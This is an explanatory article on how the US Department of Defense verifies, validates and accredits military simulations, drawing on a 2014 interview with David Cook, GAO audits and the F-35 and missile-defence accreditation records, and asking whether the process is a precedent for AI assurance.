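# Verification, validation and accreditation of US military simulations as a precedent for AI assurance

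## What the Pentagon accredits, and the 2014 interview about it

Verification, validation and accreditation, or VV&A, is how the US Department of Defense decides whether it can rely on a model or simulation for a particular job. A model represents a system or process as equations, computer code or a scaled-down physical copy, and a simulation runs a model over time. Specialists check the simulation against its specifications and against the real world. An official then certifies that it is good enough for a stated use. The department has required some version of this since 1994, and the current rules date from September 2024.

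In March 2014 David Cook, a VV&A practitioner, explained the procedure in an interview that Luke Muehlhauser published as *David Cook on the VV&A process* (2014). Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. AI assurance is the production of evidence that people can rely on an AI system for a given use. Whether VV&A is a useful precedent for it depends first on what the Pentagon certifies, which is narrower than the word "accredited" suggests.

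### Why the military simulates

In December 1987, the congressional auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, published a study that set out the reasons for simulating weapons. GAO (1987) started from the premise that decisions to buy major weapons should rest on tests that replicate combat conditions, but the services often cannot run enough of these tests. Live tests are expensive and can use up the weapon. Safety and secrecy rule out some conditions, and a test range may have no adequate stand-in for the enemy's equipment. One Army model that GAO examined covered up to 30 days of air raids on a division, too large an operation to stage as a live test. A simulation also lets analysts repeat an engagement hundreds of times while changing one condition, or study a weapon before it is built.

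A simulation can be no better than its builders' understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, and it can't answer a question nobody thought to put into the model. Youngblood and Pace (1995), in *An Overview of Model and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, mention that investigators blamed inadequate models for the loss of at least one fly-by-wire aircraft (one that a computer helps to steer). They also thought that shrinking defence budgets were forcing the Pentagon to rely more on simulations.

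### Three definitions

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), better known as Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, gives the current definitions. Verification means determining that a model or simulation and its associated data "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". Validation means determining the degree to which they are "an accurate representation of the real world" for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the "official certification" that a simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose".

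Cook traces VV&A back to the Civil War, when gunners used printed tables that gave the powder and elevation needed for a desired range. Suppose an officer works out such a table from a formula. Verification means checking that the figures follow from the formula. Validation means firing the cannon and measuring where the shot lands. Cook says accreditation was implicit, because the Secretary of War authorised the printing. A table can be arithmetically correct and every shot can still fall short of the target, because the formula leaves out air drag. A table that works for one gun may be useless for another, so the authorisation has to name the gun.

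Under the modern rules, the Pentagon accredits a simulation for a "specific intended use". The Department of Defense defines this as a detailed statement that covers the class of problem, such as whether to field a weapon, and the kinds of output, such as engineering measures or statistics. It also covers how the simulation will run, for instance with a human operator in the loop or by the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws many random inputs and reports the spread of results. Accreditation therefore applies to a given version of the simulation, with given data, for a purpose written down beforehand, and not to the simulation in general. A new purpose requires a new decision.

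Validation determines how accurate a simulation is, but accreditation is a decision to accept or refuse it, so someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough. The instruction's term for these thresholds is "accreditation criteria".

People who work in the field also mix up "verification" and "validation". GAO noted in 1987 that a few scientists used them the other way round. In the 2014 interview, Cook once says "verification" when he is describing accuracy about the real world, which is validation. He also once misstates the instruction's number as 5000.81.

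### The interview

When he spoke to Muehlhauser, Cook was an associate professor of computer science at Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas, with more than 40 years in software development and management. Earlier, at AEgis Technologies, he had been a VV&A agent for the Airborne Laser, a programme to shoot down missiles with a laser carried on an aircraft. A VV&A agent carries out the checks and recommends a decision on accreditation.

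The interview appeared on 7 March 2014 and has six questions. Muehlhauser asked to whom Instruction 5000.61 applies, how many accreditation authorities there are, and whether anyone had ever been held accountable for an accredited model that failed. Other questions covered the history of VV&A and a remark in one of Cook's papers about having to "backtrack" and fill in blanks long after development. The last question was about formal verification, mathematical proof that code meets its specification, which Cook had never used on a project.

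Neither man mentions AI in the interview. Its relevance to AI has to be inferred from its setting, which offers only limited support. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) counted 16 interviews with domain experts that year as strategic and expository research, a label that describes the kind of work more than its purpose. Muehlhauser's *Research Updates* (2014) listed the conversation with Cook alongside others on safety-critical systems, programs that are correct by construction and safety in future AI systems. But the same list included interviews on space colonisation and America's response to biological threats, so being listed did not mean that a subject was considered a lesson for AI.

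A better clue comes from Steinhardt and Muehlhauser's *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014), in which Steinhardt proposed explaining AI safety to other researchers in terms of poorly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a piece with that framing, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and that the framing did not appeal to some people. Muehlhauser's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), an interview from a month later, does touch on autonomous robots and makes the same distinction between building a system right and building the right system. The interview with Cook seems to be part of the same interest in how engineers come to trust complex software. MIRI did not pursue the subject for long. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published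 in June, it announced that it would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most such work to other organisations.

### The audit of 1987

Before the Pentagon had a department-wide procedure, its simulations depended largely on the habits of whoever ran them. GAO's study of three Army air-defence simulations is the best record of what that meant in practice. ADAGE and Carmonette had been used in the programme for the DIVAD, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, which the Pentagon cancelled in August 1985. COMO III had been used in studies of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile.

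GAO judged each model on 14 factors in three groups. Seven concerned theory, design and input data, such as whether the model suited the question and whether it portrayed the weapon and the battle properly. Four concerned how well the model matched the real world: verification, statistical quality, sensitivity testing (seeing how far results move when an input changes) and validation. The remaining three covered management, documentation and candour about weaknesses.

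Each simulation had strengths and gaps. Carmonette was about 30 years old and built for ground combat. It portrayed a battalion's firefight of about 25 minutes, although the DIVAD was meant to protect a division. Most of the studies GAO examined left out fixed-wing aircraft. The modellers had at one point used data on a Soviet gun, the ZSU-23, to represent the American one, but they later corrected the error. The number of runs per scenario also varied widely. The analysts told GAO that they had run each scenario in one part of ADAGE 500 times. For Carmonette they generally did 10 runs. For the Stinger study with COMO III they ran each scenario only once, so they could not tell whether differences between scenarios were real or due to chance.

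All three models were weak on validation. GAO found no comparison of ADAGE or COMO III with operational tests. Carmonette had once been checked against a field experiment in tank warfare, but that check did not include the DIVAD. For the gun, the Army compared one model with another, regarding the Carmonette study as a validation of ADAGE. The two models' results differed substantially at first. They came reasonably close after analysts aligned the inputs and the size of the battle, but diverged again after later changes to Carmonette, and no one could determine why.

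Even the period when the models agreed is weak evidence, since two models can share a mistake, and something like that seems to have happened here. The ADAGE modellers had to change their data in a dispute over how far away the gun's crew could see aircraft, and GAO judged that the compromise figures did not properly describe what the DIVAD could detect.

GAO concluded that it would be "imprudent" to use such results directly in major buying decisions until the weaknesses were corrected, though they could still help find possible problems in a weapon. It had picked its three cases by judgement and drew no conclusion about other simulations. GAO also found, more broadly, that the office of the Secretary of Defense had issued no formal guidance specifically on simulations. One of the office's directives encouraged the use of "properly validated" simulation in testing without explaining how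 to validate it, and the Army's own rules dealt mostly with management.

The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. In later notes to *DOD Simulations* (1987), GAO marked its call for guidance as implemented because many Pentagon directorates had acted or were acting. It marked its other proposal, to explore requiring a statement about validation with every set of results, as not implemented. The Army never repaired the three models as GAO had asked. It had stopped using Carmonette and ADAGE and was modifying COMO III for particular studies.

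### From the 1994 directive to the 2024 instruction

The armed services issued guidance before the Department of Defense did. According to Youngblood and Pace, the Army issued a regulation on managing its models in 1992 and a pamphlet on VV&A in 1993, and the Navy issued interim guidance that same year. The Pentagon had already set up a Defense Modeling and Simulation Office in 1991 to coordinate the field.

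Directive 5000.59, *DOD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Management*, set the Department of Defense's first department-wide VV&A requirements on 4 January 1994. Each military service and defence agency had to set its own VV&A policies and accredit any simulation that supported the Pentagon's top decision-making bodies, such as the board that oversees major purchases. The directive also defined verification, validation and accreditation in terms very close to today's. Youngblood and Pace counted this as an achievement in itself, because earlier definitions had sometimes contradicted each other. Formal sign-off was the larger change from 1987. None of GAO's 14 factors was an official certification, and GAO had declined to combine them into an overall rating, but the directive required a component of the department to reach a verdict.

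Instruction 5000.61 followed on 29 April 1996, assigning responsibilities and setting procedures for carrying out the policy. A *Recommended Practices Guide* came out that November. Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000) report in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* that a government team had finished revising the instruction by July 1999. The department did not reissue it until May 2003.

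The successive versions differ most in scope. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2003) required verification and validation of every model in current use. It required accreditation only for simulations that supported major decisions and those used in joint training and exercises, and let each component decide about the rest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2009), reissued on 9 December, removed that discretion and required components to accredit all models and simulations supporting the department's "processes, products, and decisions".

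The version of 17 September 2024 keeps the wide scope but narrows accreditation from "an intended use", the 2009 wording, to "a specific intended use", with the three-part definition given above. The department also tells components to balance the effort against the importance and risk of the decision, so a minor study need not take as much effort as a major one. Since December 2024, simulations used in operational and live-fire testing have had separate rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024).

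Cook's history agrees with this record where they overlap. He told Muehlhauser that parts of the department had been doing VV&A with little coordination, and that the Pentagon created the central office in the 1990s to bring them together. He also correctly dated the guide to 1996. His statement that every model needs accreditation was correct under the 2009 text, which was in force when he spoke, but would have been wrong six years earlier.

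Cook gives a different account of the causes. He says the need for VV&A grew out of computing, as machines became powerful, simulations spread and grew complex, and engineers learned from one another through bodies such as the Society for Computer Simulation. He had been president of the society and admits to being "a bit biased" about it. He does not mention GAO's audit, or the budget cuts and worries about legal liability that Youngblood and Pace put first in 1995. It is hard to tell how much the audit contributed. The 1994 directive came six years after it and does not list GAO's report among its references, but the department had by then agreed to write guidance of roughly this kind.

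The audit does count against Cook's claim that verification and validation have "almost universally" been part of software development in the department, and that the requirement to accredit is the critical addition. GAO found no documents showing that anyone had verified ADAGE or Carmonette, only the recollections of analysts who said they had checked the code or had colleagues review it. The auditors acknowledged that programmers often do such checks without recording them, so Cook may be right that verification was routine. That explanation is weaker for validation, because in the DIVAD's case the Army itself pointed to a comparison between two models, and GAO found no formal effort to validate either of them with real-world data on the gun.

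## How a simulation is verified and validated

When analysts compared one DIVAD model with another in the 1980s, they had no department-wide guidance on how to check either model against the gun. The 1994 directive provided definitions but no method. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) criticized the directives for containing almost no statistics. The directives did not discuss what it would mean for a simulation's output to be "close" to the results of a field test.

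The Department of Defense addressed much of that complaint in Manual 5000.102, its December 2024 rules for operational and live-fire testing. The rules apply where a simulation's results replace live data, meaning measurements from real tests, exercises or combat. Testers must now write down what they will accept before they see how well the simulation performs.

### What to compare, and under what conditions

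The work begins with the specific intended use. Suppose a programme office has a model that predicts how far away a new radar will detect an aircraft, and wants to use the predictions to help decide whether to field the radar. The organisation responsible for accreditation then sets acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For the radar, it might require the average error in predicted range to be less than 5 km. These criteria come early because they determine how much live data the programme has to collect.

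The testers also choose response variables, the outputs they will compare with live measurements. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) advises against broad outcomes such as mission success, which live tests can rarely measure precisely. It recommends specific measures that strongly affect the outcome, such as detection range.

Even a specific measure can have a poor criterion. The National Research Council panel looked at a simulation of the sensor-fuzed weapon, an Air Force munition for attacking tanks. When the weapon damaged part of a tank, Air Force testers checked whether the simulation had rated that part likely to be damaged. They had no matching check for the parts that survived, so a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

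Then the testers list the conditions they will vary, which for the radar might be the aircraft's altitude and the weather. A model may be valid in some conditions and not in others, so the department also makes them describe any condition that could affect the results but that they will hold constant or leave out. The 1998 panel found that analysts tended to vary one input at a time around a central scenario, which can miss combinations, such as rain that matters only when the aircraft is flying low. The manual instead calls for designed experiments, which spread the trials across the whole range of conditions.

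Live data can come from the contractor's own tests, government tests, training or combat, and testers can start with components before the whole weapon is ready. The live conditions have to be comparable with those in the runs for record, the simulation runs whose results count as official test evidence. For example, the command launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile averaged 482 hours between serious failures in one laboratory test, but only 32 in its first operational test, when soldiers handled it normally. Handling was not the only cause of variation, because an earlier laboratory test had given 63 hours. Still, a reliability model validated on the 482-hour figure would have overestimated the time between serious failures in the field by a factor of 15.

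Verification goes on alongside this work. Engineers check the code against the design and change inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change by a sensible amount. The guidebook places a final verification after all adjustments to the model and before the decisive comparison with live data. It gives less guidance on how to do verification than on how to do validation. It cites a 2020 review by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, which found the existing guidance on verification too generic.

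### How many live trials are enough

The manual requires a statistical justification for the amount of live data, such as a power analysis, which estimates how many trials it takes to detect an error of a given size. Suppose that the radar's live-minus-predicted error has a standard deviation of 10 km from one trial to the next. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5 km bias, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard approximation gives

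n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 31.4

or about 32 live trials. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The fraction 10/5 is the random variation divided by the bias that the testers are looking for. Because the formula squares this fraction, finding a bias half as large takes four times as many trials.

A programme that can afford only 8 flights would reliably detect only biases of about 10 km or more, twice the limit. It would miss a 5 km bias about seven times in ten.

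A test that finds no significant difference may therefore prove very little. If the average error over 8 flights is 3 km, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 km to 10 km, which is consistent with both a perfect model and one whose bias is nearly twice the limit. The guidebook makes the same point about ordinary significance tests, which start by assuming that the model and reality agree. It describes an alternative, the equivalence test, which assumes they disagree until the data show that the error is within the limit. For the radar, a model with no bias would need about 35 trials to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test.

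The guidebook's example of a pass-or-fail comparison shows how weak a small test can be. A model succeeds in 8 of 22 runs, and the real system succeeds in 1 of 4 trials. The standard test gives a p-value of 1, and the guidebook concludes that there is no evidence against the model. But if the real system had failed all four trials, the p-value would have been about 0.28, still well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Four trials could hardly have provided evidence against this model unless the real system had done much better than predicted.

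Conversely, a very large sample can make a trivial error statistically significant. This is another reason to decide beforehand how large an error must be to matter.

Testers must also report the uncertainty in the simulation's results. Running more trials averages out random variation, but it doesn't reduce a constant error in the measuring equipment or ignorance about an enemy weapon. The guidebook recommends keeping these kinds of uncertainty separate. For example, if nobody knows exactly how strongly an enemy aircraft reflects radar, analysts can run the simulation many times for each of several plausible values. They might then report a 60% to 85% chance of detection at a given distance, because a single figure wouldn't show how much the result depends on the unknown reflection.

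### Why the same data cannot serve twice

After the comparison, the modellers use the live data to improve the model, make new predictions and test again. Cook described the same loop to Muehlhauser and said that "the model is never finished." In his example, designers of a new fighter start with equations and perhaps a one-tenth-scale model in a wind tunnel, then correct their computer model when a prototype flies.

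The loop can tempt analysts to use the same flights both to tune a model and to validate it. Many simulations have adjustable parameters, and with enough of them a model can match a handful of tests without being able to predict the next one, a problem statisticians call overfitting. The Department of Defense therefore forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. If the radar's engineers tune their model on 32 flights, a close match to those flights is no evidence of accuracy, and they need a fresh set of flights to validate the new version.

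The 1998 panel had recommended much the same thing under the name "model-test-model-test", but it also wanted the last test to use scenarios outside those the modellers had fitted. The manual's rule requires new data without specifying how different they must be from the old, so a second set of flights on the same clear afternoon would satisfy it while revealing little about how accurate the simulation is in rain.

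### Two of Cook's examples

Cook's example of a laser model shows why a statement of intended use should be narrow. The model might accurately predict how a beam travels through the upper atmosphere by day but fail at night, when temperatures differ. It might also be accurate for a beam bouncing off a flat surface but inaccurate for uneven ground. If the accreditation lists these limits, someone planning a night engagement can see that the model does not cover it. Averages can hide such a problem, because a model that predicts 10 km too much by day and 10 km too little by night has an average error of zero over equal numbers of day and night trials.

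His other example, a second-hand story that many simulation classes use, is harder to prevent through documentation. A model calculated how much runway an aircraft needed from its weight and the altitude, temperature and humidity. The take-off was then delayed by several hours. The aircraft was carrying more fuel than planned, the air had grown warmer and thinner, and an inexperienced pilot advanced the throttle too slowly. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with little damage.

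Cook concluded that the simulation was accurate but that people had not used it properly. That seems right about the equations, but the model also left little margin for error, and deciding whether a model is fit for use includes deciding how much margin to allow. An intended use of "calculating take-off distance" would have covered this flight. A rule to rerun the calculation if the weight or weather changed might have helped. Instruction 5000.61 requires a record of the date of the data behind an accreditation, but that doesn't ensure that anyone at the airfield checks the current temperature.

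Cook also repeated two stories about reused code that he called "certainly imaginary". In one, a simulated laser beam ran out of fuel because its code had been written for a missile. In the other, simulated kangaroos fired rifles because their code had been written for soldiers. The National Research Council panel took the reuse of old models seriously and proposed a working presumption that an old simulation will not suit a new weapon until someone shows otherwise.

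### When there is little or nothing to measure

Sometimes the system being simulated does not exist. Cook's example was a crewed Mars lander, for which verification and validation may consist of estimates that experts have to certify as the best available. He had faced a milder form of the problem on the Airborne Laser. Before the weapon was built, modellers predicted its performance from mathematical principles, data on other lasers and simpler earlier models. When the laser was fired, its beam differed slightly from the predictions, and the modellers adjusted their models.

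Cook uses "anchoring" to mean tying a model directly to real-world data, and "benchmarking" to mean comparing it with an independently developed model, expert opinion or similar events. He accepts both as sources of validity, but the department's guidebook ranks them far apart on its scale for referents, the bodies of knowledge about the real thing that people compare a simulation with. Expert judgement is at level 1, predictions from physics at 2, field tests of a prototype at 7 and real operational data at 9. A model's overall score can't exceed the level of its best referent, so a simulation compared only with expert opinion gets at most 1 out of 9, even if it matches that opinion perfectly.

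Most programmes have live data for some conditions and none for others. The Department of Defense tells them to plan their tests to extrapolate as little as possible. When they have to extrapolate, they can sometimes rely on physical law. In the simplest case, for example, a radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar reflection, so a radar that detects one aircraft at 100 km should detect another with a tenth of the reflection at about 56 km. The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the testers still have to state its limits and estimate the uncertainty.

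Validators can also divide a model into parts and validate each part, along with the connections between them. This makes laboratory tests useful even when nobody can test the whole weapon. The connections may be the weak point. The 1998 panel examined RAPTOR, a program that estimates a system's reliability from the reliability of its components. The panel thought RAPTOR would be useful only if there were already good operational data on each component and it was reasonable to assume that components fail independently.

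If there are no live data to compare with the simulation, testers may use expert review, a more detailed model or an analysis of how sensitive the results are to each input. The manual presents these as ways to find out what information, "if any", the simulation can provide. It also warns that missing live data may rule out accreditation for the untested conditions, which leaves much of the decision to the judgement of whoever signs the accreditation.

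### What agreement between models can prove

Cook said that no reputable expert would trust a single model with a life-or-death decision, and that people in his field consult several independently developed models. But independence is hard to achieve, and the National Research Council panel warned that agreement between models can mislead when the models share unverified assumptions.

Software engineers have studied a similar problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. The method works only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that different people sometimes made the same mistake, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Butler and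 Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

Some mistakes are independent. The computer scientist John Regehr notes that the bugs his group finds in compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, are usually deep inside, where compilers differ from one another. He suspects that Knight and Leveson's programmers made similar errors because more of their difficulties came directly from their shared specification.

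On that reasoning, comparing two military simulations is a good way to find coding errors but a poor way to find errors in assumptions both teams share. The Pentagon's rules ensure that teams share some assumptions. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on how simulations represent foreign forces. This keeps simulations consistent, but it also means that two teams can write their code separately and still use the same mistaken estimate of an enemy missile.

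The radar example illustrates how correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging models. Suppose five models each have a typical error of 10 km. If the errors are independent, the average of the five predictions has a typical error of about 4.5 km. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 7.7 km, and adding more models with the same correlation would not bring it below about 7.1 km.

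Philosophers have had the same argument about climate models. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker concluded that the arguments she examined did not show that an interesting prediction was likely to be true when the models of the day agreed on it. Corey Dethier reports that others in the field share this conclusion and attribute it to a lack of independence among the models, but he thinks they are wrong about the reason.

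Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, since at least one of the models must be wrong. In the early 1990s the Army compared its new M1A2 tank with the older M1A1 in three ways. A computer-only simulation favoured the new tank. A "virtual" simulation, a type that can put real equipment into an artificial setting, found no improvement, and a field test confirmed this result. Immature software in the tank was part of the problem. Benchmarking could have warned the Army that something was wrong, but the Army needed the field test to know which simulation to believe.

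### Models of social behaviour

Nearly all of these methods are weaker for models of how people behave. In *Validating and Verifying Validation and Verification*, Lustick (2012) observed that the department had long experience and detailed protocols for models based on natural science, but was growing more interested in models based on social science and had to work out how to evaluate them. He thought a unified approach was possible and proposed a "ladder" from basic assumptions about what exists up to data, with similar questions about inference and accuracy at each rung.

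Analysts can share a common set of questions and still lack the evidence to answer them. For example, a hypothetical model might predict whether a government will fall after a disputed election. Analysts can't stage 32 elections under matching conditions to test it, and they have no equivalent of the radar formula for applying results from one country to another. The modellers probably built the model using the best-known past cases, so the rule against reusing data excludes those. The remaining evidence is a few unused cases, expert opinion and other models, but the experts and modellers may all have learned from the same history.

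Human behaviour is also a problem for ordinary weapons models, as the Javelin's failures when soldiers used it suggest. The 1998 panel thought simulation was clearly feasible for questions where the user's actions have little effect on performance, such as how fast a crew can unload a cargo plane.

### What formal verification adds

Cook doubted that formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof rather than scarce trials, would help much with accreditation, because they show that code is correct, not that it matches real-world data. He also thought they took too much time for many projects. He had taught the basics of formal methods but did not know any colleague who had used them.

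André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Muehlhauser a more favourable account. His tool, KeYmaera, proves statements about a controller together with the physical motion it controls. A proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a simulation tries only a limited number. Platzer had once seen a model of the European Train Control System in which the designers had chosen where braking should start largely from a few simulations. A small increase in the train's speed led to a collision. KeYmaera also helped a researcher at Johns Hopkins University find two subtle flaws in the controllers of a skull-surgery robot, which its developers had already checked using the best current practice.

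Proofs can help with validation too, by exposing assumptions people did not know they were making. Platzer's group proved that a ground robot would avoid stationary obstacles. When they let the obstacles move, the proof failed until they set a limit on the obstacles' speed. The resulting controller kept away from narrow doorways, which puzzled the group until they realised that something might come round the corner too fast for the robot to see in time. A separate, unverified controller kept hitting obstacles, and its developers confirmed that partly hidden ones were the problem.

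Cook was right that a proof about code does not establish that a model matches the world, but he understated what trying to write such a proof can reveal. Someone still has to measure how fast the obstacles move. Platzer acknowledged that a correct proof can fail to apply to reality because its assumptions do not hold. For example, if a cart comes round the corner faster than the model's limit, the robot may hit it even though the proof is correct.

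## Who accredits a simulation, and how well accreditation has worked

The checks on a simulation end in a recommendation, which an official can accept or refuse. As Cook described the process to Muehlhauser, the verification and validation team writes a formal letter restating the simulation's intended uses and limitations. It attaches its evidence, such as test results, reviews, real-world data and the other models it used for comparison. The accreditation authority then signs a letter approving the simulation for named purposes, listing its limits and any special conditions.

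The authority can be a committee or a single person, usually the head of an organisation, though Cook thought senior officials had probably delegated the job to each project. He said authorities "are not authorized based on knowledge, simply on position." They rely on specialists for the knowledge. One may understand laser beams, another can read the code, and a third can tell whether the targeting data describe a valid target. No single official could check all of that, so the signature adds little to the specialists' work unless the person signing is willing to refuse accreditation.

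The signature at least identifies someone to blame if the simulation is wrong. Cook gave the example of an accredited simulation that predicts a new aircraft will carry 100,000 pounds, when the finished aircraft can carry only 5,000. The authority, he said, "would certainly bear some of the blame". Muehlhauser asked for a historical case of an accredited model failing and the authority being held to account. Cook replied that he knew of real failures but could not discuss them, because most of his projects were classified and he had signed non-disclosure agreements. He instead told the runway story and the two jokes about reused code. None of these describes an accreditation authority facing consequences, so the interview does not establish whether any authority ever has.

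### Who decides for operational tests

A programme office has a stake in whether a simulation of its weapon is accredited, since one that overstates the weapon's performance can help it through testing. This is the main argument for having someone else accredit the simulations used in operational tests, which try out a weapon under realistic conditions. The armed services have separate operational test agencies for that work. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018), the Missile Defense Agency accredits its own models for use in development. For operational tests, a separate test agency sets the criteria, examines the evidence and advises the commanding general of the Army Test and Evaluation Command, who decides whether to accredit the model.

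The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the services' test agencies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that DOT&E must by law approve the operational test plans of every major weapons programme. Congress created the office in 1983, and it reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces DOT&E's origins to a series of scandals, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the DIVAD, the anti-aircraft gun whose simulations GAO audited in 1987.

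### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 fighter has to survive modern air defences that American test ranges cannot reproduce in realistic numbers. The programme therefore planned to finish its operational testing in the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots in cockpits fly simulated missions using the aircraft's software. In its annual report for fiscal 2020, DOT&E called the simulator the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, short of combat against a comparable enemy.

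The simulator was due by the end of 2017, but the scored trials did not take place until September 2023. Contract problems and development work caused early delays. By 2020 the buildings, cockpits and digital terrain existed, but engineers were still struggling to make the models of the aircraft, its weapons and the enemy work together, and pandemic travel restrictions kept the teams apart. DOT&E warned that unless the programme validated the simulator with data from instrumented flights, the simulator might misrepresent the aircraft and mislead the people deciding whether to buy it.

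The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The operational test agency had recommended accreditation, and the committee made the decision. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, affecting the model of the F-35, the simulated battlespace and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. The test team then ran all 64 required trials in September. Pilots defended against cruise missiles in 22 trials and against enemy aircraft in 11. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

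DOT&E allowed the trials to proceed because it had assessed the "mitigations for the deficiencies" and judged that the testing would be adequate. It gave this explanation in one sentence of its annual report and did not describe the mitigations, so an outside reader can't tell whether the 65 deficiencies were minor or could have changed who won a simulated battle. Accrediting a simulator with known flaws can be justified, since an accreditation letter is supposed to list limits and the alternative here was no test against these threats at all. But the justification depends on how the flaws affected the results, which the public account omits.

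The wait for an accredited simulator delayed the formal decision on full-rate F-35 production by years, but did not stop the purchases that the decision was meant to control. Once expected at the end of 2019, the decision had to wait for the trials and came in March 2024. By the end of September 2023 the programme had produced 628 aircraft for the US services, excluding those used for developmental testing. Including foreign customers, the total was over 900, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). Breaking Defense expected approval to make little difference to the number of aircraft built, because production had already reached its ceiling.

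The accreditation is also out of date, because it covered the software version used in 2023. Test pilots had begun flying a newer version in March 2022, and engineers started putting the matching aircraft model into the simulator in August 2024. That model was still not accredited in DOT&E's 2025 account of the programme, *F-35 Lightning II*, and the US services had by then received 812 aircraft. DOT&E gives the planned accreditation date as early fiscal 2027 (late 2026) in one passage, and as summer 2027 in another, for both the original site in Maryland and a new one in Nevada. The programme had contracted for only one more update to the simulated F-35 after the next year's release, and DOT&E called this unacceptable.

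### Missile defence

Missile defence relies even more heavily on simulation. The system links radars, satellites, ships and several kinds of interceptor, and the Missile Defense Agency can't safely stage a large attack on all of it. Instead, engineers connect a model of each part to a common computer framework, feed in simulated enemy missiles and see how the models respond. The results affect which equipment the military fields and how many interceptors its crews plan to fire at each incoming missile.

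The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency had used models that were not accredited for operational testing to test most of the system-wide capabilities it delivered from 2015 to 2017. For one delivery, meant to improve defence of the US homeland, the test agency could not accredit eight of the most important models of environmental conditions such as gravity and the atmosphere. Test agency officials told GAO that models not accredited before a delivery were generally not accredited later.

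Missing evidence was one cause. The Missile Defense Agency had agreed to supply data at least 60 days before each official ground test, but test officials said it had never provided everything on time. Failed and postponed flight tests also left less real-world data to supply. The agency replied that the testers had recently changed their requirements. The testers had stopped giving partial accreditations in 2015, so some of the poor record may reflect stricter grading. Stricter grading can't be the whole explanation, because GAO had found similar problems since 2009.

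Other models had enough data but were inaccurate. In 2016 the test agency compared simulated radar tracking with real tracking and found that some of the modelled radars performed better than the real ones. The error spread to other parts of the system that used the radar data, leading, for example, to an overestimate of how well Aegis, the Navy's missile-defence system, could launch an interceptor using another sensor's data. The models also oversimplified the debris left after an interception, which matters because the defenders have to find any surviving warhead among the fragments and decide whether to fire again.

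The third cause was that testers could not trace the simulated enemy missiles back to the intelligence agencies' assessment of the threat. In one ground test, a model of part of the defence system rejected the intended enemy missile and substituted its own, so the parts of the system were not all responding to the same attack. The test agency told GAO that the set-up could not show whether other models had done the same.

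The agency did not state in its delivery documents whether the models were accredited or how their flaws affected the results. A commander could therefore accept a new capability without knowing how weak the evidence was. The agency also estimated that it needed $99 million more than it had requested for 2017–2022 to verify, validate and accredit its models.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to accredit the models and disclose their status. It said the Missile Defense Agency was working with the testers and had made significant progress over the previous year, and it asked GAO to close both recommendations. GAO acknowledged the progress but thought it was too early to close them.

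DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal 2025, confirms that the rate of independent accreditation has risen but gives no figures. Nobody had yet validated the models of debris after an interception, seven years after GAO criticised them, and the Patriot air-defence system still had no accredited model for these tests. The Missile Defense Agency withdrew funding from a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E wrote that nobody can fully assess how effective the system is without such a tool.

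### Cuts to the testing office

While these gaps remained, the Pentagon cut the office that had been reporting them. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He reduced its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to Military Times (2026). Hegseth said the changes would save an estimated $300 million a year and make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient.

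GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar areas. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by January 2026. The air warfare group had 14 positions before the order, 4 just after it and 6 in January.

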